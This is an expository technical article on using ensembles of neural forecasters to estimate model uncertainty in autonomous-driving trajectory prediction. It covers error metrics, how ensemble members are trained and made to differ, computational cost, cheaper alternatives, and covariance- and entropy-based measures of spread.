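# Estimating the model uncertainty of trajectory forecasts in autonomous driving with ensembles

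## Trajectory forecasts, their errors and the two kinds of uncertainty

Trajectory forecasting, also known as motion prediction, means estimating where the other people and vehicles on a road will be over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars depend on it because a car that reacts only to where others are now will brake late and merge badly. Forecasts are often wrong, some far more than others, so engineers want an estimate of how much to trust each one. One way to get this estimate is to train several forecasting models in parallel, give them all the same scene, and measure how far apart their forecasts are. Such a group of models is called an ensemble, and each model is a member.

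### What goes in and what comes out

In a conventional self-driving system, perception software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds. The forecasting model predicts where each of them will go. A planner then chooses the car's path, using these forecasts as its primary input, according to *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced a widely used collection of recorded traffic scenes. Forecasting errors therefore directly affect how the car drives. If the model predicts that a cyclist will go straight on when she is about to turn, the planner may steer for a gap that will not exist.

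*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which shows what a typical model takes in. The dataset records the position, size, heading and velocity of each road user ten times a second. It also includes the state of the traffic lights and a map of lane centres and boundaries, road edges, stop signs and crosswalks. In the dataset's benchmark, a model gets one second of the past and has to forecast the next eight (*MotionLM*, 2023). In Argoverse 2, a model gets five seconds of the past and has to forecast the next six, while the forecast in the original Argoverse covered only three seconds.

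Longer forecasts are much harder. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compares two learned forecasters with the crude assumption that road users keep their current velocity. The learned models predicted positions more accurately over short time horizons, but most of that advantage had gone by eight seconds.

One path per road user is rarely enough, because a car near a junction may turn or go straight. Each distinct kind of future is called a mode. Current models usually predict six candidate paths for each road user, each with a confidence score (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026, *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*). Training needs no human labelling, because a recording already contains what happened next, but it doesn't contain the other futures that were possible.

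### Measuring the error

The standard error measures compare a forecast with the path the road user really took. Write $p_t$ for the forecast position at time step $t$, $y_t$ for the true position, and $T$ for the last step. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE), both in metres, are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert p_T - y_T\rVert .$$

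When a model puts out $K$ candidate paths, researchers usually report the error of the best one:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t^{k} - y_t\rVert .$$

The minFDE does the same for the final position. In a small example, a car drives straight ahead at five metres a second, and a model predicts two candidate paths. Path A goes straight but a little too fast, and path B turns right. Positions are in metres, sideways and forward.

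| Time | True position | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 0 m | (0, 5) | 0 m |
| 2 s | (0, 10) | (0, 11) | 1 m | (3, 6) | 5 m |
| 3 s | (0, 15) | (0, 17) | 2 m | (8, 9) | 10 m |

Path A has an ADE of 1 metre and an FDE of 2 metres, while path B has an ADE of 5 metres and an FDE of 10 metres. The minADE is therefore 1 metre, whatever probabilities the model gave the two paths. Suppose it gave path A a probability of 0.3 and path B a probability of 0.7. A planner that acted on the likelier path would have been 5 metres off on average. Weighting each path's ADE by its probability gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8 metres. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) report this weighted figure next to the minADE in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a study from the self-driving company Waymo.

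The minADE counts only the guess closest to the true path, so it can reward a model for scattering its guesses. A model that ignored the scene and spread its guesses evenly from left to right would often have one land close to the true path. Thuremella, Yang and colleagues (2025) object to the measure for this reason in *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* and call such guesses "shotgun" predictions. The review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) points out that the distortion grows with the number of guesses, and that with enough of them almost any model reaches a deceptively low error.

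Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, proved that when only the closest of many random guesses counts, the best-scoring distribution is roughly the square root of the true one, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If a car is nine times as likely to end up at one spot as at another, the best-scoring model makes the first spot only three times as likely. This happens because one more guess in a crowded region barely lowers the expected error, while a guess in an empty region can prevent a large one. Thiede and Brahma also tested the result on a bell curve, scoring 256 guesses at a time against 50,000 true values, and the square root gave the lowest error.

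With only a few carefully chosen guesses, the incentive can reverse. Knoche and colleagues observe that distance-based scores also reward a model for placing several redundant paths in the most likely mode. In either case, minADE is a poor test of whether a model's probabilities are right.

Comparing forecasts by their best path can mislead with ensembles. Five members with six paths each yield thirty candidates, and the best of thirty will usually beat the best of six even if no member has improved. *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2022), for example, scores an ensemble by how far its best member's average displacement error falls below its first member's. This score cannot be negative, because the first member is one of those compared.

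### Motion uncertainty and model uncertainty

Motion uncertainty, which the technical literature calls aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the road user's own open choices and from noise, and more data cannot remove it. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a car that drives up to a T-junction without indicating. If half the drivers at such a junction turn left, the best possible forecast is one half for each side, however many recordings the model learns from. If the two turns put the car ten metres to the left or ten metres to the right, the standard deviation of its sideways position is ten metres, even for a perfect model.

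Now suppose the car swings out to the right because its driver is about to make a left U-turn. Few recordings show this, so a model will probably forecast a right turn. The swing may well differ from an ordinary right turn in speed or angle, and a model trained on thousands of these U-turns could learn the difference. The error comes from what the model has not learned, and more data would reduce it. This kind of uncertainty is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty.

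Together the two make up total uncertainty. When a covariance matrix describes the uncertainty (the generalisation of variance to positions with several coordinates), they simply add, as in the equation that *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) takes from the law of total covariance:

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma_{\text{motion}} + \Sigma_{\text{model}} .$$

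Waymo's scaling study gives an idea of how this looks in practice. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes on recordings from 447,000 hours of driving. They describe the training loss, a measure of how badly the forecast probabilities fit what happened, as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, $D$ is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants. The last two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The first, $E$, does not, and it stands for the randomness in traffic itself. As the researchers spent more computation on training, the loss fell, but the curve bent towards a floor. They leave open whether that floor is the true randomness of traffic, and suspect that some of it may come from the limited information that perception passes on.

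The division between the two kinds of uncertainty has a weak point, because what counts as motion uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. If the inputs leave out indicator lights, the forecast for a car signalling left is as uncertain as the forecast for one that is not. More data of the same kind will not reduce this uncertainty, but adding indicator lights to the inputs would.

Examples are usually scarce in driving data. Most recorded vehicles go straight at a constant speed, so Ettinger and colleagues searched a far larger archive for merges, lane changes and unprotected turns. Collecting the remaining rare cases by driving around is hardly practical because, according to Zhou and colleagues, encountering one of them again can take billions of kilometres.

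Forecast errors are much larger in the worst cases. On Argoverse 2, Thuremella and colleagues found that the most likely path from MTR, a large forecasting model, had an ADE of 1.94 metres over all cases. Over the worst one percent, the ADE was 13.20 metres and the final position was off by 34.66 metres. They ranked the cases by measured error, so the worst ones were bound to have large errors, and some must be junctions where the driver simply took the other turn. But when they compared the hardest tenth of cases for three different models, around a third of each model's list appeared on neither of the others. If road users' free choices caused all the errors, one would expect the lists to overlap more.

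### Why a model's own probabilities are not enough

The probabilities that a forecasting model assigns to its modes can describe motion uncertainty accurately, as they do at the T-junction with one half for left and one half for right. They are less reliable in rare situations. Training adjusts the probabilities to fit recorded outcomes, so where there are almost none, the data barely constrain them. The model then carries over whatever worked in common scenes that look similar. In the U-turn example, it might give the right turn a probability of 0.95 because it was trained on thousands of ordinary right turns and hardly any U-turns. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that when planners use forecast probabilities, those probabilities come from the same unbalanced dataset as the forecasts, so both can fail together.

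A low probability can also be correct. If one driver in ten thousand does something odd without warning, 0.0001 is the right forecast, and the uncertainty about that driver is motion uncertainty. Model uncertainty is about whether the estimate of 0.0001 is right, which cannot be determined from the mode probabilities.

The problem also occurs outside forecasting. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) conclude in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, a survey of neural networks for self-driving, that output probabilities fail to capture model uncertainty and very often lead to confident mistakes. This is worst under distribution shift, when the data a model receives differ from its training data. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, most trajectory forecasters still account only for motion uncertainty.

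### Several models instead of one

An ensemble is meant to supply the missing estimate of model uncertainty. Engineers train, say, five copies of one forecasting model on the same recordings, each from different random starting values (there are other ways to make members differ). The five forecasts end up nearly the same where recordings are plentiful. Where recordings are scarce, many different models fit the data about equally well, and the random start has more influence on which one training arrives at, so the forecasts tend to drift apart. All the members' candidate futures for one road user form the forecast set, and a spread is any number that expresses how far the members' forecasts differ. At the T-junction, all five members should give each side a probability of one half, so each forecast is wide but the five agree. For the car that swings out before its U-turn, one member may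 forecast a right turn, another a stop and a third a U-turn. A spread that compares the members with one another should therefore reflect model uncertainty but not motion uncertainty.

The modern form of the method goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Researchers had long averaged several networks to improve accuracy, and these three examined whether such a group also gives good estimates of uncertainty. They trained the networks independently, recommended five as a default, and found that the combined output was less certain on kinds of input that were absent from training. On a toy problem with twenty training points, they also found that the variance among networks that each output a single number gave a worse estimate of uncertainty than an ensemble in which every network also learned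 to estimate the noise.

Weather forecasters had long used ensembles. Since 1992 the European and American weather centres have run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions, because the atmosphere magnifies small errors in the initial measurements. They expect the forecast to be less accurate when the runs differ more. In practice the weather often falls outside the range of the runs because the spread is too small. The comparison with driving is also loose, because weather centres vary the starting conditions as well as the model, while the five copies of a traffic forecaster all receive the same input, so an error in that input affects all of them.

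The method can also fail when members trained on the same recordings make the same mistake, since five identical wrong forecasts have no spread. Still, the spread has the practical advantage of being available immediately. The ADE and FDE can be computed only seconds later, when the other car's true path is known and the planner has already acted. Can the spread be used to estimate the error before it can be measured?

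## Building and training the ensemble

Building an ensemble takes little new engineering because each member is an ordinary forecasting model. Zhou and colleagues describe their whole training method in two lines, which is to build the copies and then train each one independently on the dataset. Written out in full, the procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a forecasting model. Any model that learns from recordings will do.
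2. Copy its structure M times. The copies have the same layout, but each has its own parameters.
3. Set the parameters of each copy to different random starting values.
4. Train each copy separately on the same recordings. The copies exchange nothing during training, so they can train at the same time on different machines.
5. In the car, give all M members the same scene.
6. Collect their forecasts in one forecast set, and note which member produced which path.

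With five members, dividing every path's probability by five makes the probabilities in the forecast set sum to one. Engineers cannot average paths that share a number across members, because path 1 of one member may turn left while path 1 of another goes straight. Ettinger, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Motion Forecasting Models with Ensemble Distillation*, trained twenty copies of Wayformer, a forecasting model from Waymo. Each copy predicted 64 paths per road user, so the ensemble produced 1,280 for each. The team merged these into a short list with a routine that repeatedly picks the path covering the most probability and then moves the picked paths to the centres of their groups.

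Merging the members' forecasts makes them easier to handle, but it loses track of which member made each forecast, which is needed to calculate the spread. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu et al., 2024) keeps the members' forecasts separate and passes all of them to the planner.

### What makes the members differ

If all members started from the same parameters and processed the recordings in the same order, they would end up as practically the same model, and the spread of their forecasts would be close to zero everywhere. Members usually start from different random parameters instead. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each lowering the loss on a small batch of examples, so the final parameters depend partly on the initial ones.

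Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained the same image classifier from several random starts and found that the resulting parameters had almost nothing in common. Different parameters alone are weak evidence that the networks behave differently, since reordering a network's internal units changes its parameters but not its output. So they also counted the images that two networks labeled differently. Networks from different starts were about equally accurate, but their labels differed on far more images than those of snapshots from a single training run.

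The researchers then showed the networks photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, and measured how much the probabilities of five networks differed, with zero meaning identical. Five independently trained networks scored 0.384, and five snapshots of one training run scored 0.153. Five variations on one finished network scored between 0.034 and 0.155, depending on the method used to produce them. Trajectory forecasting models are neural networks too, so random starts should have a similar effect on them, though its size may differ.

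The order of the training examples also makes ensemble members differ. Fort and colleagues varied the starting values and the order separately, and found that both have an effect but that the starting values matter more. The effect of order grows when training takes larger steps. Varying both takes no extra work, because one random seed usually controls both. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that imitate crash simulations, built its ten members by training with seeds 0 to 9.

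Bootstrapping also changes which examples each member gets. From a training set of N recordings, one draws N at random and puts each back after drawing it, so some recordings occur several times and others not at all. Shao and colleagues combine this with random starting values. The chance that a particular recording is missing from one member's training set is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37 .$$

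If five members each train on a bootstrap sample of a dataset with a single U-turn, about two of them will train without it. Their forecasts for the next U-turn will probably differ from the others', which is the kind of disagreement the ensemble's spread should reflect. But each member trains on only about 63 percent of the distinct recordings, and driving datasets already contain too few recordings of rare situations. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, whose method most of these studies follow, found random starting values sufficient in practice, and Fort and colleagues note that bootstrapping can even make small ensembles worse.

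Some researchers train each member on slightly different inputs. In *Pedestrian Trajectory Forecasting Using Deep Ensembles Under Sensing Uncertainty*, Nayak, Eskandarian and colleagues (2023) estimated the noise in each measured position, sampled three versions of every recorded walk, and trained each of their three members on one version. Weather centres similarly vary the starting conditions of their forecasts. The spread of the members' predictions then includes some of the uncertainty about where the pedestrian was, which is useful for a planner but makes the spread a less pure measure of model uncertainty.

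### Members of different design

Copies of one design share its weaknesses, so if it handles sharp turns badly, all five copies probably will too. Thuremella and colleagues avoided this by combining three already trained forecasters of different designs: AutoBot with 1.5 million parameters, Wayformer with 16.5 million and MTR with 60.1 million. AutoBot's predictions often stray from the lane markings, which makes them less accurate in general but better for sharp turns and irregular paths.

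They did not retrain any of the models. For each case, they took the path that each model rated most likely and averaged the three paths, weighting them by the models' confidence scores, scaled to sum to one. Confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, for example, become weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The table gives the average displacement error in metres on two datasets, nuScenes and the larger Argoverse 2. Each row's worst one percent are the cases where that model had its largest errors.

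| Forecaster | nuScenes, all cases | nuScenes, worst 1% | Argoverse 2, all cases | Argoverse 2, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 3.23 | 15.49 | 2.46 | 14.60 |
| Wayformer | 2.49 | 13.47 | 2.50 | 15.10 |
| MTR | 2.55 | 13.03 | 1.94 | 13.20 |
| AutoBot and Wayformer | 2.50 | 12.69 | 2.33 | 13.75 |
| All three | 2.25 | 11.27 | 1.87 | 11.73 |

On nuScenes, the three models together were about 10 percent better than the best single model. On Argoverse 2, the gain over all cases was only about 4 percent because MTR was already far ahead of the others, but the gain was 11 percent in the worst one percent of cases.

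Averaging the forecasts fails when the models predict different modes. If one model predicts that a car will go straight and another that it will turn, the average is a path between the two that no driver would take. Mixing model designs also makes the spread harder to interpret, because a weak member's less precise forecasts increase it even in ordinary scenes. Still, according to Thuremella and colleagues, Distelzweig and colleagues found that combining three different designs gave more varied and more accurate forecasts, and better confidence estimates, than using copies of one design.

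### Better accuracy is not better uncertainty

An ensemble can do two jobs: its combined forecast can be more accurate than one model's, and its spread can indicate how far to trust that forecast. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Write $p_m$ for the position that member $m$ forecasts for some moment, $\bar p$ for the average of these positions and $y$ for the true position. Then

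$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert p_m - y\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p - y\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert p_m - \bar p\rVert^2 .$$

The members' average squared error equals the squared error of the averaged forecast plus the members' variance, which is one way to measure their spread. If two members place a car 1 metre and 3 metres to the left of its true position, their average squared error is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. The averaged forecast is 2 metres off, so its squared error is 4, and the variance is 1.

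Averaging therefore lowers the squared error below the members' average by exactly the variance. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, explains that averaging also never raises the loss above the members' average under the loss functions normally used to score probabilities. Both members in the example are too far left, and moving each forecast another fifty metres left would increase the remaining squared error of 4 but leave the variance at 1. The value of the spread as a warning depends on whether members tend to differ more where their shared error is larger.

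### How many members

The driving studies use small ensembles. Nayak and colleagues use three members, Zhou and colleagues use up to ten, and *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Itkina and Kochenderfer, 2022) compares five with ten. Extra members should improve the estimate of the forecasts' spread and make the ensemble less likely to miss a rare manoeuvre. If the members' forecasts are normally distributed, the standard deviation computed from $M$ of them is typically off by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{2(M-1)}$. If one training run in five would produce the right forecast for some rare manoeuvre, the chance that no member produces it is $0.8^M$.

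| Members | Typical error of the standard deviation | Chance that every member misses the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 51% |
| 5 | 35% | 33% |
| 10 | 24% | 11% |
| 20 | 16% | 1% |

With three members, the spread for a single road user is a very rough number. Measured results partly support this. Itkina and Kochenderfer trained forecasters on slow cars and checked whether the members' probabilities varied more for faster ones. Their score amounts to how often the variation is larger for a randomly chosen fast car than for a randomly chosen slow one, so guessing would give 50 percent. Five members reached 69 percent and ten members 91 percent. When the road layout was unfamiliar instead, both ensembles reached only 55 percent. In both tests, the error of the most likely path was practically the same with five members as with ten.

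Larger ensembles are rare. On the Waymo benchmark, the twenty-member ensemble of Ettinger and colleagues had a minADE of 0.549 metres, compared with 0.545 for the published single Wayformer. The ensemble's mean average precision, which also depends on whether the probabilities favour the right path, was 0.446, compared with 0.412 for the single model. The ensemble therefore improved the confidence scores more than the paths themselves.

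### What an ensemble costs

Arnez and colleagues point out that memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of members, both in training and in the car. An ensemble of five members needs five training runs, five sets of parameters and five times the arithmetic for every forecast. Running the members in parallel saves time but requires more hardware.

Thuremella and colleagues measured 64 milliseconds per input for MTR on a data-centre graphics processor. Five copies would hold about 300 million parameters and take 321 milliseconds if they ran one after another. A planner that updates ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for everything. Combining MTR with the two smaller models took 101 milliseconds and 1.6 times the arithmetic of MTR alone, so mixing sizes takes less computation than copying the largest model. Zhou and colleagues achieved ten updates a second with ten members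 on an older consumer card, but in a simulator and with a model they chose themselves.

### One larger model instead

If five models need five times the compute of one, that compute could instead be used for a single larger model. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that the larger model gives the same benefits, including better uncertainty estimates. They compared ensembles with single networks on image classification.

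The ensembles' members differed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but individual members were also less certain about unfamiliar images. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the variance between members was nearly the same for both. In their tests, therefore, the differences between members added little information beyond the members' own probabilities.

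They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that had the same overall score. Both improved on a single small network for much the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a shifted set. They conclude that the variance between members mainly measures how much a bigger model would help, and advise caution in reading it as model uncertainty. They still consider ensembles a dependable way to improve a network, since training one large model to the same standard is not always easy.

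The evidence from driving is mixed. AutoBot and Wayformer together have less than a third of MTR's parameters, yet they were slightly more accurate than MTR on nuScenes. On Argoverse 2, which has more than five times as many trajectories, MTR alone was clearly better. This suggests that a large model needs a large dataset to outperform smaller ones. Ettinger and colleagues tuned their single Wayformer to perform as well as it could without overfitting (fitting the quirks of its training data), and the ensemble still scored higher. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) likewise reports that splitting one network into several independent thinner ones improves performance once the memory budget is large enough.

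Itkina and Kochenderfer's slow-car test suggests that the uncertainty results for images don't carry over directly to trajectory forecasting. The fast car was more uncertain in only 24 percent of pairs when measured by the ten-member ensemble's combined probabilities, which is worse than guessing, but in 91 percent when measured by the variation between members. For unfamiliar road layouts, the combined probabilities worked better, reaching 78 percent compared with 55 percent for the variation. The differences between members can add information, but apparently not for every kind of unfamiliarity.

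### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods aim at the same estimate with less computation. The table counts what each one needs for a single model design.

| Method | Training runs | Work per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of M members | M | M full passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout with B samples | 1 | up to B full passes |
| Several heads on a shared trunk | 1 | one pass through the trunk, one through each head |
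| Distillation of M members | M + 1 | one pass |
| Evidential network | 1 | one pass |
| Bayesian last layer | 1 | one pass and a short calculation |

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's connections at each step. Engineers normally stop using it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, so the network gives a slightly different forecast each time it processes the same scene. The variation among these forecasts serves as the spread. Nayak and colleagues, for example, used a dropout rate of one half. The method needs only one training run and one set of parameters, but the repeated passes still take time. According to Arnez and colleagues, engineers usually apply dropout only in some of the deeper layers, so the earlier layers need to run only once per scene.

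Dropout produces less variety than training networks independently. In experiments by Fort and colleagues, dropout versions of a network made predictions close to the original's, while the predictions of independently trained networks differed much more. Some driving studies, including *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, use both methods.

Another way to save computation is to share most of the network. A trunk processes the scene once, and several small output sections, called heads, each turn the result into a forecast. The heads start from different random values and may train on different bootstrap samples. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates model uncertainty this way for a system that learns to drive by trial and error. Ettinger and colleagues report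 that the version of Wayformer with several heads needs 1.96 times the arithmetic of the version with one. But all heads depend on the same trunk. If the trunk drops a detail, such as a wheel already turned to the left, no head can recover it, and the heads may all be wrong together.

Distillation trains a single model, the student, to imitate a whole ensemble. Ettinger and colleagues ran their twenty ensemble members over the training scenes, merged their forecasts, and trained the student to give high probability to both those forecasts and the path the road user actually took. The student reached a mean average precision of 0.438, close to the ensemble's 0.446, and used only 1.36 times as much arithmetic as the single Wayformer.

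Training a single student on the ensemble's average works well for accuracy, but it loses the spread among members. For example, one ensemble might have five members that each give left and right a probability of one half, while another has ten members, five certain of left and five certain of right. The first shows only motion uncertainty, while the second shows model uncertainty. Both average to one half for each side, so a student that learns only the average gives the same output for both. Ettinger and colleagues mention a method for image classifiers that preserves the distinction, but they do not try to preserve it in their own student.

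Evidential networks put out an amount of evidence along with each probability. Itkina and Kochenderfer start from a forecaster that chooses among 64 fixed candidate paths. For each path $c$, their network computes

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, r(z \mid c), \qquad P(c) = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{c=1}^{64}\alpha_c .$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training examples that followed path $c$, $z$ is a compressed description of the current scene, and $r$ is large when examples of that path were common near $z$. At a familiar T-junction, left and right might each have an $\alpha$ of 500. The total $\alpha_0$ is then above 1,000, and each side has a probability of just under one half. In a scene unlike anything in the training data, $r$ falls to zero, every $\alpha_c$ is 1 and the total is 64, so a low total indicates high model uncertainty. The network computes these values separately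 for the road user's past movement, the road layout and the surrounding traffic, so an engineer can see which of the three is unfamiliar.

The method recognised unfamiliar inputs better than the ten-member ensemble did, with 96 against 91 percent for fast cars and 84 against 55 percent for road layouts. However, its forecasts were somewhat less accurate. In the slow-car experiment, its most likely path had an ADE of 4.71 metres, compared with 4.33 for the unmodified forecaster and 4.24 for a five-member ensemble. Itkina and Kochenderfer note that the component that estimates $r$ can be brittle and slow to train, and that it works poorly when the description $z$ is large. As built, the method also requires a fixed list of candidate paths.

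A Bayesian last layer keeps almost the whole network fixed and treats only the parameters of its final layer as uncertain. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, apply this to forecasts of how a person's body will move, such as the positions of the joints over the next second. The network turns each input into a list of numbers $\phi$, and the final layer turns $\phi$ into a forecast. Because that last step is linear, the uncertainty follows from a formula without any sampling:

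$$\kappa = 1 + \phi^{\top}\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i}\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\phi .$$

The sum runs over the training examples, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a constant. Multiplying the forecast's covariance by $\kappa$ widens the forecast. Suppose $\phi$ is a single number, and both $\phi$ and $\lambda$ equal 1. If $\phi$ is also 1 for a hundred training examples, $\kappa$ is 1 + 1/101, or about 1.01. If $\phi$ is 0 for all training examples, $\kappa$ is 2 and the variance doubles.

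Across nine test settings, SPARC gave the best probabilities of all the methods compared, including a deep ensemble. On the main dataset, the tenth of cases with the highest $\kappa$ had 1.79 times the average error. Hossain and colleagues caution that $\kappa$ depends on the quality of the network's learned features. If the network turns an unfamiliar movement into the same numbers as a familiar one, $\kappa$ stays low. In traffic, SPARC would also be limited because it widens the region around one forecast and adds no alternatives. For the car that swings out before a U-turn, a high $\kappa$ could indicate to the planner that the forecast right turn may be wrong, but the U-turn would still be missing from the candidate paths.

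## Computing the spread from the members' forecasts

The spread is simplest to compute when each ensemble member forecasts a single path for one car. Each member then gives one position for any future moment, such as three seconds ahead. Engineers usually start by computing the mean and covariance of these positions.

### The mean path and the covariance

Write $p_t^m$ for the position that member $m$ forecasts for time step $t$, and $M$ for the number of members. The mean path runs through the average positions, and the covariance describes how far the members lie from them:

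$$\bar p_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_t^m, \qquad \Sigma_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_t^m-\bar p_t\right)\left(p_t^m-\bar p_t\right)^{\top}.$$

The covariance is a two-by-two matrix whose diagonal holds the variance along each axis. The other two entries are equal, and they are positive if the members that place the car farther ahead also tend to place it farther to the left.

Suppose five members forecast where a car will be in three seconds, in metres ahead and metres to the left.

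| Member | Position | Distance from the mean (ahead, left) | Ahead squared | Left squared | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (21, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (22, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | (19, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (18, −1) | (−2, −1) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | | | 10 | 2 | 4 |

The mean position is (20, 0). Dividing the sums by five gives

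$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The simplest measure of spread is the square root of the covariance matrix's trace, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Here it is $\sqrt{2.4}$, or about 1.55 metres, the root-mean-square distance of the members from their mean position.

The covariance matrix shows the direction of the spread, which its trace does not. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025) use the square roots of the covariance's eigenvalues as the half-lengths of an ellipse's axes in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, a study of robots that move among pedestrians. In the example, the half-lengths are 1.53 and 0.26 metres, and the long axis points 22.5 degrees to the left of straight ahead. The members differ mostly in how far the car will get and hardly at all in which lane it will be in.

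Dividing by $M$ makes the variance too small, because a few forecasts lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of a very large ensemble. On average it is a fifth too small with five members and a third too small with three. Dividing by $M-1$ corrects this and raises the example's spread to 1.73 metres. The choice of divisor does not affect which scenes rank as most uncertain as long as the number of members stays the same, but it matters when a planner uses the spread as a distance.

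### Entropy as a single number

Entropy is another way to reduce the covariance to one number. For a continuous quantity it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability density, so it is high when the probability covers a large area. If the positions follow a two-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, with covariance $\Sigma$, the entropy is

$$H = \ln(2\pi) + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\Sigma .$$

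The determinant in the example is 2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the entropy is 2.84 − 0.92 = 1.92 nats. Nats are the unit for entropies computed with natural logarithms. Halving the area of the ellipse lowers the entropy by 0.69 nats. A negative entropy only means that the area is small.

The trace depends mostly on the longer axis of the ellipse, while the entropy depends equally on both axes. The entropy is therefore misleading when the members lie on a line. Five members at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 metres, all in the middle of the lane, have a covariance determinant of zero and an entropy of minus infinity, although the outer two are four metres apart. Two members always lie on a line, so the formula needs at least three. Adding a small fixed variance in both directions keeps the entropy finite. With 0.01 square metres, a standard deviation of ten centimetres, the entropy of these five members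 is 0.88.

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, turn this entropy into two scores for a whole path, modelled on the ADE and FDE. The average predictive entropy (APE) is the mean over all time steps, and the final predictive entropy (FPE) is the value at the last step:

$$\text{APE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad \text{FPE} = H_T .$$

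Suppose the distances between the five members' forecasts in the example are a quarter of their three-second values after one second, and half of those values after two.

| Time | Determinant | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.000625 | −0.85 |
| 2 s | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 3 s | 0.16 | 1.92 |

The FPE is 1.92 and the APE is 0.54. Because the APE averages logarithms, early steps at which the members almost coincide can lower it a lot. With finely spaced time steps, two scenes can have very different APEs because, after a tenth of a second, the members differ by two centimetres in one scene and ten in the other.

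### Adding each member's own uncertainty

So far each member has forecast only a position. A member can also forecast how uncertain that position is, by putting out a variance $\sigma^2$ next to the mean $\mu$. Nayak and Eskandarian train their members to do this with the loss

$$\frac{\ln\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $y$ is the true position along one axis. The first term makes a large variance costly, and the second makes a small variance costly when the error is large. For a given squared error, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals it. In scenes that look alike to the model, the variance therefore settles near the average squared error.

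An engineer can then treat the ensemble as one forecast that picks a member at random and draws a position from that member's distribution. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, and the average square for member $m$ is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. With $\mu_*$ for the average of the members' means, the total variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\left(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{motion}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - \mu_*^2}_{\text{model}} .$$

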